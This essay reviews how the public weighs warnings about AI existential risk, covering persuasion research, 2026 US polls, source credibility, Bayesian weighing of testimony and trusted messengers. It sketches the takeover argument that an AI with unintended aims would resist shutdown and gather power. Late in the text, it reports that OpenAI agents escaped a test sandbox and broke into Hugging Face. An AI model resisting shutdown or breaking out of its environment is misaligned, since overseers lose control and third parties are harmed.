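# Trust, respect and persuasion in public communication about AI risk

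## What it means to consider an argument about AI risk

Public communication about AI risk means telling people outside the field that advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm. Researchers, company employees, campaigners and politicians all do it. The gravest harm they describe is existential, meaning that AI might cause human extinction or permanently take away humanity's power over its future. Most listeners cannot check the technical claims for themselves, so much of their response depends on whether they trust the speaker, what they think the speaker wants from them, and how the conversation feels to them. Social psychologists have studied these influences for about a century, mostly with other topics.

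In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publicly quit because he feared that AI could be on a path to wiping out humanity. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters story, reports that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. Suppose two people hear this on the radio. Marta, a nurse, spends an evening reading about it. She can now explain why some researchers are worried, and she thinks their reasoning is partly sound and partly guesswork, but she does not know what to think about the risk. Dennis, who runs a hardware shop, joins a campaign to halt AI development that same week, gives it money and hands out leaflets. When a neighbour asks why a computer program would harm anybody, he can only answer that the people who build it say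 it might.

Both of them heard a fragment of an argument that runs roughly as follows. AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including building better AI. They make these systems by training, which adjusts a vast number of internal values until the behaviour looks right, and nobody can yet reliably tell from a trained system what it will pursue in untested situations. A system with an unintended aim would have reason to keep its makers from switching it off, and to gain money, computing power and influence, because these help with almost any aim. If it were also better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, they might be unable to stop it, and the loss of control could be permanent. Critics dispute each step. Some doubt that present methods will lead to such abilities, some doubt that capable systems would have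 such aims, and some expect developers to notice and correct the problem in time.

These are object-level arguments, meaning they are about the claim itself. The fact that a man gave up a good job to make the claim is a different kind of reason, because it is about the speaker.

The cases of Marta and Dennis show the differences between six outcomes that studies of persuasion often blur together. Attention is noticing the message at all. Understanding is being able to restate the claim and the reasons for it. Consideration is weighing those reasons together with the reasons against, while staying free to accept or reject the conclusion. Belief is the view a person ends up with, priority is how they rank the matter among their other concerns, and action is what they do about it. Marta paid attention, understood and considered, but went no further. Dennis paid attention, then moved to belief,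 priority and action without understanding or considering the argument. A researcher would record only Dennis as a success if she counted signatures, and only Marta if she tested comprehension.

The six are not successive steps, as Dennis shows. The field has long made distinctions of this kind. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) count William McGuire's reception-yielding model, from around 1970, among the field's milestones. The model treats taking in a message and yielding to it as distinct events with distinct causes, but it leaves out the step of weighing the message in between.

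### Trust and the amount of thought

The most influential account of how people weigh an argument is Petty and Cacioppo's *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). They wanted to explain why decades of experiments had produced conflicting results. An expert source made a message more persuasive in some studies, made no difference in others, and made it less persuasive in a few.

Petty and Cacioppo start from the premise that people want to hold correct attitudes but lack the time and energy to examine every message. They use the term "elaboration" for how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue, on a continuum from no thought at all to scrutiny of every argument. How much a listener elaborates depends on her motivation, for example whether the matter affects her personally, and on her ability, which depends on what she already knows, how clear the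 message is and whether something distracts her. When both are high, she relates the arguments to what she knows and judges them on their merits, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion. When either is low, she takes the peripheral route and relies on a simple cue. In their example, the US Treasury Secretary argues for a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own return under the new rules, while another backs the plan because he finds the Secretary credible.

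Trust can enter this process in three ways. The first is as a shortcut, as with the second taxpayer. Petty and Cacioppo include cases where a listener believes a speaker because the speaker seems to be arguing against his own interests. Noticing this takes some thought, but the listener isn't thinking about the merits of the claim, so they still class it as peripheral. Dennis's confidence in a man who gave up his job is of this type.

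Trust can also change how much a listener thinks about an argument. Petty and Cacioppo's fourth postulate is that a variable may increase or reduce scrutiny, and trust could plausibly do either. Marta might decide that a serious person's argument deserves an evening of her time, or she might take his word for it and move on.

Trust can also bias the thinking that does take place, so that favourable or hostile thoughts come more easily. To show when bias is likely, Petty and Cacioppo contrast a couple choosing a mortgage, who want the best loan and do not mind which bank offers it, with parents deciding whether their children are delinquents. The parents find one of the answers threatening, and their reasoning will tend to bend away from it. A claim that one's children may not live out their lives looks more like the parents' case. A great deal of elaboration therefore does not guarantee consideration,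 because a person can spend all of it looking for arguments for the answer they already prefer.

A person can also understand an argument without considering it. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One elaborates on each question by relating it to what he has learned, and picks the answer he judges true. The other understands every question and could repeat it afterwards, but he answers without elaborating, using rules such as "a" is seldom right.

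Even when both routes end in agreement, the route a listener takes matters to a communicator. Petty and Cacioppo's seventh postulate is that attitudes formed mostly by thinking about the arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and hold up better against counterargument than attitudes formed mostly by cues. On that view Dennis's conviction is fragile, and a rival expert with a confident manner might undo it. Petty and Cacioppo add two qualifications. Frequent repetition of a cue can sustain an attitude, and a campaign with weekly meetings provides that repetition. Also, a person who has already committed himself, by voting or buying for instance, may become more motivated and better able to think about what he hears next. Dennis could join first and study the arguments afterwards, although by then he would have a stake in the answer.

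Whether a piece of information is a cue or an argument can depend on who is judging it. Petty and Cacioppo define an argument as any information that helps a given person judge the merits of the thing in question, and people differ in what they count as merit. For someone asking whether AI companies will keep their systems under control, the companies' honesty is part of the evidence, so it would be wrong to dismiss her distrust as a mere shortcut.

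The standard complaint against the model is that this flexibility makes it hard to prove wrong, since one variable can play so many roles. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a reference article, reports this objection and describes a rival account, the unimodel, in which the two routes are a single process that handles both easy and hard information. It also reports that a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter, covering 134 effects, broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. The model is much more useful as a list of possible ways a listener might respond to a warning about AI than as a forecast of which one will occur.

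### From supplying numbers to making partners

Communicators have theories about their listeners, which they usually leave unstated. According to the deficit model of science communication, people ignore or resist experts because they lack knowledge, so the remedy is to supply it. In the dialogue model, communication runs both ways, and the public brings knowledge and values that the experts need. Morgan and Fischhoff (2023) give a practical reason for dialogue in risk communication: nobody can know what information people need without talking to them, or how well a message works without finding out how people interpret it. Undark's *To Sway Science Skeptics, First Listen to Them* (2018) explains that respecting the public's view of a technological risk means granting that people may have legitimate concerns that experts miss, without having to say that the public is right.

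*Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, by the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff (1995), is the best-known account of how practitioners came to this view. It describes twenty years of risk communication as a series of stages, each based on the hope that one more thing would be enough.

At the start, experts believe they only have to get the numbers right. They work in silence, which looks suspicious if the risk later becomes an issue. So they release the numbers, which are rarely clear without explanation. Confused readers add their own uncertainty, and suspicious readers adjust the estimates up or down to allow for the bias they assume. Next the experts explain what the numbers mean, which requires finding out which few facts matter to people's decisions. Then they point out that people already accept similar risks. This comparison tends to annoy people, because they accept a large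 risk when it brings a large benefit but have no reason to accept even a small risk that brings none. After that the experts try to show that the technology's benefits outweigh its risks, and discover that the way they frame this trade-off can change whether people find it appealing.

The last two stages concern the relationship between experts and the public. In the first, experts learn to treat people with respect, partly because listeners who cannot yet judge a message look first at whether the communicator seems trustworthy, and partly because people fear that those who disrespect them are also shutting them out of the decision. Courtesy alone can still seem like a tactic to weaken opposition. In the final stage, experts make the public partners by asking what people know and want early enough for the answers to shape the analysis.

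Fischhoff calls this history "quite speculative" and notes that nobody had documented it systematically. He also stresses that each stage builds on the earlier ones without replacing them, so inviting people to take part doesn't remove the need for accurate figures. COMPASS's *The Science of Science Communication* (2013) nonetheless recommends the paper to anyone who communicates science, and its stages apply readily to AI. Hubinger's figure, broadcast without its reasoning, belongs to the second stage. Listeners get a percentage with nothing to judge it by, and they will discount it if they suspect exaggeration.

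Most of Fischhoff's communicators run a hazardous technology and want the neighbours to worry less, whereas people who warn about AI usually want their listeners to worry more. Fischhoff allows for both, since he thinks partnership can raise concern where it is warranted and calm it where it is not. He hopes for "fewer, but better conflicts", meaning disputes about real issues without needless misunderstandings. An expert group advising the UK government (2017) similarly treated public dispute as a normal part of managing risk when trust is low, and by that standard Marta's unresolved doubts are a respectable result.

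### US opinion in autumn 2026

Before a public can have what Fischhoff calls "better conflicts", it has to have heard of the issue, and Americans had. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put concern about human survival at 73%. Two polls followed in October. One, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, asked about the pace of AI development (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The other, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, asked people to rate a list of risks (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

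| Poll | Date and sample (2026) | What the pollsters asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 US adults, online | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September; adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
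| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times | Published 8 October; US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October; 2,545 US adults | How high is the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | 33% high |

*The questions are paraphrases.*

The polls agree fairly well on slowing down AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

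Polls on extinction seem to conflict, with 73% in one and 33% in another two weeks later. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording. "Concerned" that something "could potentially" happen sets a low bar, and someone who puts the chance at one in twenty can honestly say she is very concerned and also deny that the risk is high. A third poll, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), used different wording and found that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. The samples and dates also differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but each percentage depends partly on the question asked, and none is simply the share of Americans who believe in existential risk from AI.

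Even the highest figure does not show that people accept the argument set out above. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% named humans who use AI to do harm and 33% named autonomous AI agents. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of those leaders had been issuing the warnings, so it is hard to explain the concern as simple deference to them. Distrust may well be adding to the concern, because a person who thinks the companies are reckless can fear what they build without any theory about machine goals.

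The political pattern supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Both groups had access to the same arguments. Cues from political leaders could produce such a split, since President Trump had dismissed the warnings as a hoax, but so could different news sources or different prior views of large companies and regulation.

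People can also believe a risk is real without making it a priority. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, extinction ranked well below hacking of secure computer systems, which 73% saw as a high risk, and the loss of many jobs (65%). Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears for the first time, based on data from the spring. Harm from AI to the political process ranked third, and harm to the economy ranked seventh.

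The closest figures on understanding are self-ratings from an older poll. In April 2025, Quinnipiac polled 1,562 adults, of whom 12% said they knew a great deal about AI, 35% a good amount, 34% just some, and 17% hardly anything (Barron, 2025, *Quinnipiac Poll*). Those answers concern AI in general, and people are poor judges of their own knowledge. To find out whether respondents had considered the argument for existential risk, a pollster would have to ask them to state it, name the step they find weakest, and say what would change their minds.

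None of this makes the concern foolish. Petty and Cacioppo quote the view that it may be irrational to scrutinise every message one meets in a day, and a person who relies on a well-placed source can end up with a true belief. Many poll respondents may have thought the matter through, but the polls cannot be used to distinguish them from someone like Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota. He told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he explained the larger fear by referring to "Terminator", in which, as he put it, the robots came back and killed everybody.

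## How listeners decide whom to believe

People who rely on others for their view of AI have to decide whom to believe. Source credibility is their judgement of whether a speaker knows the subject (competence), says what he believes (honesty) and cares what happens to them (goodwill). Researchers use different names for these components. *Constructing and influencing perceived authenticity in science communication* traces "expertise", "integrity" and "benevolence" to work on trust inside organisations. *‘Follow the science’*, which is about trust in scientists during the coronavirus pandemic, uses "ability" instead of "expertise".

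A speaker can lack competence, honesty or goodwill while having the other two. Suppose Marta, the nurse, hears three more warnings about AI. Her brother-in-law never lies and would do anything for her, but he lacks competence. He says the machines will take over by Christmas because he saw a video about it. A campaigner understands the technology and wants to protect her, but he lacks honesty. He quotes a frightening figure that he privately thinks is wrong, because he believes a scared public is a safer one. A manager at an AI company tells her truthfully what worries him, but he lacks goodwill, because he would stop as soon as the subject began to hurt sales. A course in machine learning might help the brother-in-law, but it wouldn't fix the campaigner's dishonesty or the manager's lack of goodwill.

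People also answer differently in surveys about scientists' expertise, integrity and goodwill. *An anchor in troubled times* reports two German surveys, from September 2019 and November 2020, that asked people why they trusted scientists. Between the first survey, before the pandemic, and the second, agreement rose from 67% to 71% that it was because scientists are experts, from 55% to 64% that it was because they follow rules and standards (integrity), and from 42% to 45% that it was because they work in the public interest (goodwill).

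### How people rate scientists

The largest set of such ratings comes from Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. They surveyed 71,922 people online between November 2022 and August 2023, asking twelve questions about scientists, each answered on a five-point scale. They also measured a fourth component, openness, or willingness to listen to others.

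| Component | Average (1 = very low, 5 = very high) | One of the beliefs measured | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | Scientists are qualified to do high-impact research | 78% |
| Integrity (honesty) | 3.58 | Most scientists are honest | 57% |
| Benevolence (goodwill) | 3.55 | Most scientists are concerned about people's well-being | 56% |
| Openness | 3.33 | Scientists pay attention to others' views | 42% |

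The overall average trust score was 3.62, and no country showed low trust. Scientists scored lower on honesty than on competence in large part because more people were undecided about their honesty. Only 11% thought most scientists were dishonest, but 31% chose the midpoint of the scale, compared with 16% on competence. This is understandable, because a listener can see that someone is a professor but has much less evidence about whether he would admit a mistake.

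Cologna and colleagues found that trust in scientists was barely higher among people with a university education, and they found no credible evidence that it was higher in countries with better science literacy scores. Both results fit poorly with the deficit model. In the United States, liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did, but in 48 of the 68 countries trust had no clear relationship with a liberal or conservative outlook.

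The survey's internet samples miss people who are not online, and in several countries it probably reached too many educated respondents. The statistical checks support using the same four components everywhere, but they do not show that a score of 3.5 means the same thing in two languages, so a ranking of countries would be unreliable. The questions were also about scientists in general, and the public may view AI scientists less favourably. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center between 2023 and 2025, in which Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists as a whole. The main reason was a belief that AI research has dangerous unintended consequences. An AI researcher who warns the public about AI risk therefore confirms a belief that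 counts against AI scientists.

The psychologists Fiske and Dupree (2014), in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*, offer a related explanation for why expertise alone does not win people over. They argue that people quickly decide whether a stranger is on their side, and therefore warm, and then whether he is competent. They asked American adults to rate 42 occupations on both qualities. According to Live Science's *Americans Respect (But Don't Always Trust) Scientists*, the group of just over 100 raters saw teachers, nurses and doctors as warm and competent, and scientists, lawyers, chief executives, engineers and accountants as competent but cold. Fiske and Dupree call the cold but competent group the "envied" professions, and SciCommBites' *Scientists Are Respected but Not Trusted* notes that people report malicious pleasure when such groups suffer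 misfortune. Most people who give technical warnings about AI are researchers, engineers or chief executives.

In a second survey, 52 people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that climate scientists had various motives. Agreement averaged 4.35 for three good motives, such as educating the public, and 2.16 for motives that reflected distrust of the scientists. One of the distrustful motives, wanting more research money, scored higher, at 3.58. The raters apparently thought that scientists could want both to save humanity and to get more funding. The sample was very small, and somewhat more liberal and educated than the country as a whole, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

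Cologna and colleagues found that average ratings of scientists were above the midpoint for honesty and goodwill as well as for competence, so "respected but not trusted" is too strong a summary. The results are compatible, because scientists can seem cold compared with nurses and still seem fairly decent when people consider them alone. Measures of warmth also mix friendliness with trustworthiness. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* separated the two and found that trust depended more on competence and morality than on warmth. Competence mattered about equally for every kind of scientist, while morality mattered more for those who work on publicly disputed topics. If this holds for AI, researchers would gain more trust by seeming honest than by seeming friendly.

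### The same article from Oppenheimer and from Pravda

Testing whether credibility changes what people take from a message requires attributing the same words to different sources, because high ratings alone do not show this. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) tested it with students in a history course at Yale. Each student read a booklet of four articles, about atomic submarines, antihistamine drugs, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against its proposition, and either version could end with the name of a trusted or a distrusted source. The article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine named as its source either J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or Pravda, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist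 Party. Beforehand, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for Pravda.

The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. They gave them again right after reading, and once more, without warning, four weeks later. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which made 244 cases of one student reading one article.

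Right after reading, the share of cases that had moved towards the article's conclusion, minus the share that had moved away, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The source affected belief, but students understood the articles about equally well either way. Out of four factual questions on each article, they answered 3.36 correctly when they trusted the source and 3.26 when they did not, a difference well within chance. Hovland and Weiss describe the reader of a distrusted source as thinking "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it".

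The name on an article also affected how the students judged its reasoning. Among those who already agreed with an article and saw a trusted name, 71.7% thought the facts justified the conclusion, compared with 36.7% of those who had not agreed with it and saw a distrusted name, although the text was identical.

Four weeks later, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Net agreement with them had fallen by 10.7 points, to 12.3%, while agreement with distrusted sources had risen by 7.4 points, to 14.0%. Psychologists call such a delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss proposed that the students remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source. Many could still name the source if asked, but they didn't think of it when they thought about submarines, so they no longer rejected the argument because of it.

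The fading of the trusted sources' advantage is better established than the rise in agreement with the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss report a significance test for the difference between the two changes but none for the rise alone. No group read the articles without a named source, so they could not tell whether naming Oppenheimer had made an article more persuasive or naming Pravda had made it less so. They also expected no sleeper effect when people associate a speaker so closely with a position that one brings the other to mind. That may well be true of AI company heads and their warnings, in which case the warnings would not become more persuasive after four weeks.

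### How much a warning is worth as evidence

Testimony is evidence, and probability theory gives a rule for how much it should count. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates of the actual risk.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, and a speaker then warns her that it is. To use his warning, she needs to estimate how likely he would be to give it if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. Say these probabilities are 90% and 30%. In 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 100, and he warns in 90 of those. In the 900 where it is not real, he warns in 270. He is therefore right in 90 of his 360 warnings, so her new estimate should be 25%.

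The same result follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

new odds = old odds × (probability of a warning if the danger is real ÷ probability of a warning if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. Her old odds were 1 to 9, so her new odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

Now suppose the speaker would warn with probability 0.8 even if there were no danger. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.125. There are now 720 false warnings alongside the 90 true ones, so the listener's estimate of the probability of danger is only about 11%. This speaker is as likely as the first to warn of a real danger, but his warning is weaker evidence because he would probably have given it anyway.

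A warning about AI is evidence of danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. Failures of competence, honesty and goodwill all reduce that difference. A speaker who does not understand AI cannot tell the dangerous case from the safe one, someone who exaggerates for a good cause may warn in either case, and someone who speaks up only when it suits him is responding to his own interests rather than the danger. If a speaker is equally likely to give the warning in both cases, listeners learn nothing about the danger from it, although the warning may still be true.

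The rule also applies to silence. If the first speaker, who is not easily alarmed, says nothing, the listener should lower her estimate from 10% to about 1.6%. If the second speaker says nothing, she should lower it only to about 5%.

In practice she will not know which kind of speaker she is listening to. If she thinks the two kinds are equally likely, a warning should raise her estimate of the danger to about 15%. It should also raise the probability she gives to his being the easily alarmed kind from 50% to 69%, because that kind gives far more warnings. She can reasonably become more worried about AI and less impressed by the speaker at once. The less likely she thought the danger was beforehand, the more the warning will make her doubt him.

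Warnings are harder to weigh when many people give the same one, because they may not have reached it independently. If ten speakers each had a likelihood ratio of 3 and had reached their conclusions independently, the combined ratio would be 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, and the listener should go from 10% to above 99.9%. But suppose one of them did the analysis and the other nine repeat whatever he concludes. Once he has warned, the nine will warn whether he is right or wrong, so each of them contributes a ratio of 1. The ten warnings then have a combined ratio of 3, and the listener should go only from 10% to 25%.

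Real groups lie in between. If each of the nine friends had checked the analysis a little, enough for a ratio of 1.2, the total would be about 15.5 and the listener would reach 63%. She therefore needs to know how the speakers came to agree. People who work on AI safety often read the same papers, take the same courses and know one another, and many chose the field because they were already worried. Reassurances from employees of one company, or from researchers who share a low opinion of AI safety, overlap in the same way.

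A survey of AI experts shows why outsiders have trouble deciding which experts to believe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI-safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make experts worried, or experts who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. In the first case, the concerned experts know something the others do not. In the second, the number of concerned experts is weak evidence of the risk. Experts also disagree too widely for listeners to settle the question by counting how many hold each view. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero.

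A listener needs to trust the speaker much less when she can check the argument herself. If he shows her that one statement follows from another, the inference holds whether or not he is honest. Only parts of the argument for existential risk can be checked this way. Marta can work out for herself whether a system with almost any aim would have a reason to avoid being switched off, but she must take somebody's word on whether researchers can read a system's aims from its internal values. Even when she can check every step, she relies on the speaker not to have left out the best objection.

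Some experimental results fit this pattern. In the Yale study, the source mattered most for atomic submarines, which few students could have known anything about. Net opinion on that topic moved by 36.0% for Oppenheimer and not at all for Pravda. On the future of cinemas, which students knew from experience, a movie-gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. With about 30 students in each group this could be chance, and Hovland and Weiss offer no explanation. A much larger experiment, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants saw a label crediting the message to an expert AI model, a label crediting it to a human policy expert, or no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label did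 not weaken them. Anyone could assess these arguments just by thinking about them. A claim about what AI systems will be able to do in five years is harder to assess that way, so its source may matter more.

### Messengers people already know

When listeners cannot check a claim, communicators often look for speakers whom the audience already trusts. *Using selfies to challenge public stereotypes of scientists* lists shared identity, along with expertise and honesty, among the things that make people act on information. This trust is partly tribal, but it also has a sensible basis. A speaker who shares the listener's values regards the same things as losses, so the listener can guess what would alarm him. If she has known him for years, she also remembers how many of his earlier alarms were false, which gives her a rough estimate of the second probability in the calculation above. Similarly,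 Cologna and colleagues found that people who thought science put too much effort into military technology tended to trust scientists less.

The British charity Climate Outreach has built its work on this idea. Ben Matthews, who co-founded a marketing agency for non-profits, describes its methods in *Messages, frames and messengers* (2026). For its Britain Talks Climate project, the charity surveyed 10,385 people and sorted the public into seven segments by core values rather than the usual age or income. It then worked out which messages move each segment and which messengers its members trust. The charity offers the results as a free toolkit and trains messengers to use it. Matthews credits the charity's neutrality for its reach, from local councils to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Climate groups in the United States take a similar approach with teachers and social-media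 personalities, according to *Trusted Messengers*, by Generation 180 and Climate Advocacy Lab.

Matthews proposes an equivalent for AI. He found organisations that do parts of this work, but none that does all of it, from audience research to free materials and training. He thinks the largest gap is in training doctors, clergy and other non-experts to reach sceptical adults who are not looking for information about AI. He draws on *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested ways of framing the risk on 1,063 people but did not compare messengers.

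Matthews is not an AI-safety insider and thinks he may have misread the field. He expects only modest shifts in opinion, from a few points to the low teens, and notes that political scientists dispute how much public opinion influences policy. He also asks whether a lack of public engagement is what holds AI safety back. He agreed with a commenter who suggested that his argument relied too heavily on the comparison with climate.

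A minister whose congregation trusts her knows no more about machine learning than they do, so her warning is only as reliable as its source. If one organisation trains a hundred ministers with the same toolkit, their congregations hear a hundred warnings that seem independent but all rest on one analysis. Such messengers can get people to consider an argument they would otherwise ignore, but they add no independent evidence that it is right. An honest minister would tell her congregation where she got the argument.

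Progress so far is slight. Matthews has turned the proposal into a project called Common Signals and is seeking up to $58,000 for a pilot survey. The survey would test messages on about 2,000 US adults and ask whom they trust to deliver them. The project's funding page listed no bids. Others have started work on parts of the idea. In August 2026 the FrameWorks Institute, a US research organisation, published *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, a toolkit for advocates that covers fields such as health, housing and labour. Karen Maria Alston, a communications specialist in Washington, has founded Hokmah, a network of trusted messengers on AI governance for religious, working-class and rural communities.

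### Experiments that change who gives the warning

Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that people trusted independent scientists on AI and did not trust chief executives. Quinnipiac also recorded low trust in AI company leaders. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, university researchers and international bodies were among the favoured sources, and one in five trusted nobody. No scientist will win everyone's trust, however. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but that Republicans and Democrats differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind.

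People may say they trust a source and still be no more persuaded by it, so experiments are needed, but there are very few. No randomised study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the same warning of AI catastrophe with different speakers.

The nearest randomised study concerns a milder subject, AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI helps the environment, to read that it harms the environment, or to read nothing. Half the messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The negative message lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The positive message raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points respectively.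 The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes the researchers measured, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and with so many comparisons that result could easily be chance.

The experiment shows that swapping one respectable source for another changes little when the message contains the facts, but it does not show that messengers are unimportant. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on the same authority, and readers had no reason to despise either speaker. Hovland and Weiss, by contrast, had compared Oppenheimer with Pravda.

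Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the closest test on catastrophe, reports two rounds of focus groups, in July and August, with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show their reaction to each passage. The first script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

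Between the rounds, details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the incident. It reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect, and that participants who would earlier have dismissed the future risks as fearmongering now found them plausible. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

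This fits the idea that people rely less on trust when they have more than a speaker's word to go on. The evidence is weak, though, because Engagious gives no sample sizes, did not assign people to scripts at random, and made other changes between rounds, such as acknowledging that the risk sounds like science fiction. It also replaced the executives with an event, so it did not test whether conservatives would have listened to a different speaker. At least in the first round, participants supported the six regulations in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

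## What listeners do when they suspect an agenda

In the summer of 2026, conservative focus groups heard warnings from the heads of three AI companies and remained unconvinced. They may have thought they knew why those men were speaking. Most adults have learned a good deal about how persuasion works from decades of dealing with salespeople, charities and politicians. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) criticized theories of persuasion for ignoring this. It uses the term "persuasion knowledge" for people's beliefs about how and why others try to persuade them. People use these beliefs to interpret a message and decide how to respond.

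Suppose Marta, the nurse, goes to a talk about AI at her local library. The speaker opens with a story about a father who fears his daughter will not live to grow up, and it moves Marta. Forty minutes later, volunteers hand out cards for a petition, and the speaker says he can only take signatures tonight, which Marta recognizes as a line she once heard from a man selling timeshares.

In Friestad and Wright's model, she has three bodies of knowledge, about the topic, the speaker and persuasion. She knows little about AI and nothing about this man, so she relies on what she knows about persuasion. First she notices that he is trying to persuade her. Shoppers do this routinely, and the experiments in *An Examination of Mediation* found that they recognise sales tactics designed to produce a particular state of mind. Next she infers that his motive is to get signatures. She had taken the story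 about the father as an explanation of why the speaker cares, but now she thinks he chose it to make her easier to persuade. Finally, she might respond by giving less weight to whatever she can't check, or by arguing back in her head and looking for flaws that she would otherwise have let pass.

In Friestad and Wright's model, people use what they know about persuasion to pursue their own goals, which need not include resisting. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of teaching notes, explains that people judge whether a tactic is appropriate as well as whether it works. Marta could recognise an appeal to fear, think it fair because she believes the danger is real, and still sign.

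She could also get the motive wrong, since the petition may really close that night, or she may not think about motives at all. The same notes say Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that people's inferences depend on how easily a motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. A listener who is struggling to follow an argument about machine goals may become suspicious only afterwards. But if she has just read that the speaker's company is about to sell shares to the public, she can infer a motive with almost no effort.

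For the reasons given in the testimony calculation, a listener can reasonably discount a warning if the speaker's motive would have led him to give it whether or not it was true. But if she can check a step of the argument herself, discounting that step because of his motive is a mistake. Arguing back at least makes her think about the content, although she may have decided on her answer in advance.

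Most of this research is about shopping. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines persuasion knowledge in terms of what consumers know about marketers. People who hear a warning about AI usually have nothing to buy, so applying the model to them relies on an analogy.

### When a message sounds like an order

People can resist a message without suspecting the speaker of anything. A patient may trust her doctor completely and still bristle when he tells her she has to stop drinking. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people believe they are free to do or think certain things, and that when a message threatens one of those freedoms, they feel an urge to restore it. He called this urge reactance. They may reject the message, think less of the speaker, or do what he told them not to do.

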